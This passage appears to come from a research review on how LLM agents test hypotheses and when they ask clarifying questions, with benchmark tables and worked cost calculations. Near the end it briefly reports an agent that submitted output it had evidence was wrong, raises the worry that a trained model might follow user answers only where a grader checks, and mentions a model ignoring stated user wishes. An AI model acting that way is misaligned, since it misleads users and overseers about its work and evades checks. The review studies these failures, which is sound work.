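With reasoning mode on, average success across the two prompts rose from 42% to 56%. With it off, the average fell from 19% to 13% under the two-rule prompt and rose to 25% under the opposites prompt.

The two-rule prompt lowered success for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B without reasoning, although Llama solved only one fewer game. Qwen3-32B's first guess, made before any testing, was right in 18 of the 80 games with the ordinary prompt but in only eight with the two-rule prompt, and it then found no further rules by testing. Having to write two rules at once, without reasoning first, may have made both rules worse.

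Some of the gains with reasoning on may come from extra thinking, since Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much per turn under the two-rule prompt. But extra thinking can't explain all of them, because QwQ-32B wrote less per turn under the opposites prompt and still won more games.

The two-rule prompt helped most with rules the models had seldom thought of. Among the models with reasoning on, average success on rules about sign, such as "all positive", rose from 14% to 72%, compared with 26% under the opposites prompt. One possible reason is that a model has to work out what the MED triples have in common to describe these failures, and sign is hard to overlook if they all contain a negative number. But the two-rule prompt lowered average success from 65% to 57% on number properties such as "all prime", which the models already proposed readily. Neither prompt can supply a hypothesis that the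 model never thinks of.

### Training the habit into a model

*Failing to Falsify* fine-tuned two Qwen3 models so that they would not need the advice. Each model trained on 72,000 examples of tests it had proposed under the opposites prompt, along with the reasoning behind them. In these examples, the ordinary prompt replaced the opposites prompt, so the model learned to search as if it had received the advice. The final games used different rules from the training games.

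They then tried the models on the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study how children reason about causes. A machine turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The model had to work out which of four or eight objects were blickets, and whether the machine needed all of them, at least one or exactly one. They also gave the models two sets of difficult mathematics problems. After each wrong answer, they told the model it was wrong and let it try again, up to five times.

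| Success before and after fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden number rules | 21% → 35% | 41% → 64% |
| Blicket test | 32% → 34% | 57% → 77% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics problems | 33% → 60% | 73% → 80% |
| Beyond AIME mathematics problems | 30% → 40% | 52% → 54% |

The larger model's gains on number rules and blickets were statistically reliable, as were the smaller model's gains in mathematics. The other four could be due to chance.

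The model that improved most in mathematics barely improved on the Blicket test, which is odd if one habit explains all the gains. The mathematics problems also didn't require a search for contrary evidence, since the researchers told the model each time it failed. Those problems measured whether a model would abandon a failed approach, a useful but different skill. To find out whether the opposites mattered in mathematics, the researchers would need a comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary tests. On the Blicket test, giving Qwen3-32B the opposites prompt worked better than fine-tuning, with 86% success.

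### When a negative test does damage

A model that proposes 1-2-10 in a number game loses nothing if the answer is "no". In the payment case, testing whether double charges matter in the same way would mean charging a customer twice and waiting for a complaint. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) observes that constraints on a task "may be invisible until violated". An agent can avoid the damage by being cautious, like the robot that went round the lava, but then it never learns whether the caution was necessary. To find out, it needs a way to break a possible requirement where the consequences are small.

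One option is a sandbox, a copy of the working environment with no connection to real customers. The agent can run its retry module against a simulated payment service, lose a confirmation on purpose and count the charges, as often as needed. But the copy contains only what its builders thought to include. If the simulated service never loses a confirmation after taking the money, the faulty module passes. Even a perfect copy would only show that the module charges twice, so something else has to identify that as a failure.

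Replaying old records doesn't depend on the builder's imagination. If the agent runs the new module on last month's request log, it will find second charges for orders that had already gone through. Old records also contain successes that the agent didn't choose, so they are good for exposing a guess that is too narrow. However, they cover only what has already happened. A log in which the business paid every bill doesn't show what to do with an unpaid one, and no log shows how a customer would react to something the agent has never done.

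In a reversible trial, the agent acts in the real setting but in a way it can undo. It might put one unstamped receipt in the accountant's folder and see whether the owner removes it. This tests the agent's guess against the owner's judgment, if the owner looks. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that unstamped receipts belong in the folder, and the owner notices one misplaced document in twenty, a receipt that stays put should raise the agent's belief only to 51%. If the owner notices nineteen in twenty, it should raise the belief to 95%. Making a trial reversible limits the harm but doesn't produce feedback. Some actions are also less reversible than they look. For example, refunding a charge doesn't cancel an overdraft fee it caused.

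The three methods work best together. The agent could search the log for orders where payment and confirmation disagree, reproduce one in the sandbox, and then try the repaired module on a few real orders while someone watches.

### What a question is worth

The agent could also ask the owner, "Does a receipt without a stamp belong in the folder?" This is a negative test of the guess that documents need stamps, because the guess predicts a "no". The agent can run this test without filing anything.

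Suppose the agent's guess is 80% likely to be right. Acting on a wrong guess would do 100 units of harm, and a question uses up 5 units of the owner's time and patience. Acting at once loses 20 on average. If the owner's answer is always right, asking loses only the 5, so it saves

$$(1-0.8)\times 100 - 5 = 15$$

Asking is generally worthwhile when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm a mistake would do, is greater than the burden of asking. With these numbers, the agent should ask unless it is more than 95% sure.

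An owner who doesn't know the answer can say so, and the agent then follows its guess. If the owner knows with probability *k*, the average saving from asking is 20*k* − 5. The saving is 15 when the owner is certain to know and 5 when the chance is 50%. Below 25%, the question isn't worth asking.

A confident wrong answer from the owner is worse. If the agent follows whatever the owner says, and the owner is right with probability *a*, asking loses 5 + 100(1 − *a*) on average. Asking is then better than acting on the guess only if *a* is above 85%. The shop owner who requested the retry module might well reply that a payment that timed out had failed, and an agent that accepted this would charge people twice.

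Overconfidence does its harm earlier, by keeping the agent from asking. An agent that is 98% confident expects to lose only 2 by going ahead, so it doesn't ask. If it is really right 80% of the time, it loses 20 on average, 15 more than if it had asked. In this example, overconfidence matters only if it pushes the agent's confidence above 95%. The overconfident card-playing models would still have asked when they reported 80% confidence.

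In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions. An agent can ask the owner whether unstamped receipts belong, but if it can't tell whether a grey smudge is a stamp, it needs a better scan.

### Noticing that something is missing

The calculation assumes that the agent knows it is guessing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 software bug reports. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing details that a programmer would need. Another copy played the user, answering from the full report or saying that it didn't have the information.

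Requiring agents to ask questions raised their success rate by as much as 74% relative to working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The simulated user could also tell agents which files to change, so part of this gain came from directions a real user might not be able to give.

The agents then received a mix of short and full reports and could decide whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt told them they could ask if anything was unclear, while a strong one told them that asking was critical to success.

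| Model | Failed to ask when it should have (neutral / strong prompt) | Asked needlessly (neutral / strong prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 66% | 0% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 94% | 30% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved in both respects with the stronger prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The measure covers only an agent's first three turns, so it misses any questions asked later.

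*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks with a total of 1,131 gaps in the information. Each task has three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". The agent can't find the answers in its files, so it has to ask a simulated person, who replies only if the question addresses one of the gaps. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

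When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the software tasks. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39% and 9%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17% on the database tasks and from 67% to 1% on the software tasks. Among later models, GPT-5.5 did best, solving 27% of the database tasks and 32% of the software tasks when it had to ask.

As in TiGanEval, a single miss fails the whole task, which makes these drops steeper. The database tasks have four gaps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them. If it had found each gap independently with that probability, it would have found all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time. The actual figure was 39%, so missed questions could explain nearly all of the drop.

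Some agents failed to ask because they had no doubt about what the task meant. When a task called for "mentorship" badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the qualifier and searched for all badges. Making it easier to ask doesn't help an agent that considers only one reading of the task. Other agents had doubts but didn't act on them. In 8 of 20 cases where Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong objective although it could have asked for help, it had explicit evidence that its output was wrong and submitted it anyway.

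*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes the same problem in an agent that turns engineering briefs into computed designs. Allowing questions corrected all six of the agent's remaining misreadings, but the agent also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. With the values in the example above, those 45 questions would waste 225 units and the corrections would save 600. At 15 units per question, the waste would be 675, and the agent would do better not to ask. Limiting questions to items that the agent itself had marked as assumptions eliminated the needless ones, but it also lost three correct results because the agent didn't ask about some of the assumptions it had marked.

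One remedy is to have a separate part of the system look for gaps in the instructions. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) separated this job from code editing, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened bug reports. The combined system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and asked fewer questions on simple tasks. But the model still decides whether to ask, and *CONTRA* (2026) found that such methods often miss necessary questions. Its own method looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does. With a limit of five questions, it had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones on all four agents tested.

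### When in the task to ask

An agent that asks at the very start may not yet know what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also access the database. But an agent that waits to ask may build on a wrong guess.

Gulati and colleagues measured how much agents' performance suffers when they get missing information late. They removed a piece of information from a task and supplied it in a message from the user after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its usual number of actions. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on their skill at asking. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

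| What was missing | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Source of data, tool-use tasks | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, code repair | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Constraint, code repair | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

In the tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through recovered 95% of the loss from not knowing it, while those that learned it at 30% recovered only 25%. If answers lost value at the same rate in the worked example, asking at 10% would save 14 units and asking at 30% would save nothing.

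Timing made less difference in the code-repair results, where learning the goal still helped a lot even at 90%. This may be because agents find it easier to rewrite code than to recover from a wrong series of tool calls. But agents normally finished some of the repairs in a single action, so all five timings were the same for those tasks, which reduces the measured effect of timing. Each row is also based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model. According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in this table that is clearly true only for clarification about the source of data at 90%.

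The researchers also let three models ask questions at any time during 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask about goals too late. That may be true in general, but in these office tasks, supplying the goal at any point made no reliable difference.

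An agent should therefore check its understanding of the goal within its first few actions, then ask about details when it finds they are missing. This works less well for constraints, because neither the user nor the agent may think to mention them. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an incomplete goal would raise success by 15.3 percentage points but would do little to prevent constraint violations.

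### Rewarding good questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to ask. It earned 0.3 points for a question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Leaving the final reward aside, a question with probability *q* of addressing a gap was worth asking when

$$0.3q > 0.1(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 25\%$$

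After practising on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more new tasks. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its questions on the other, so it hadn't just memorised what to ask about one kind of task.

A fixed reward penalizes every question equally. In the worked example, a 5% chance of being wrong was enough to justify asking, because a double charge would do so much harm. For a badly named file, even a 25% chance might not be enough. An agent that learns one threshold for both will ask too little about double charges or too much about file names.

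The reward also depends on a list of gaps that the benchmark's designers wrote. A model could earn it by working out what users need to tell it, or by predicting which questions are on the list. If it learns the second, it may question users carefully but follow their answers only where it expects a grader to check. The late o3 checkpoint sometimes went against plainly stated wishes that it had already read, so asking would not have prevented those failures.
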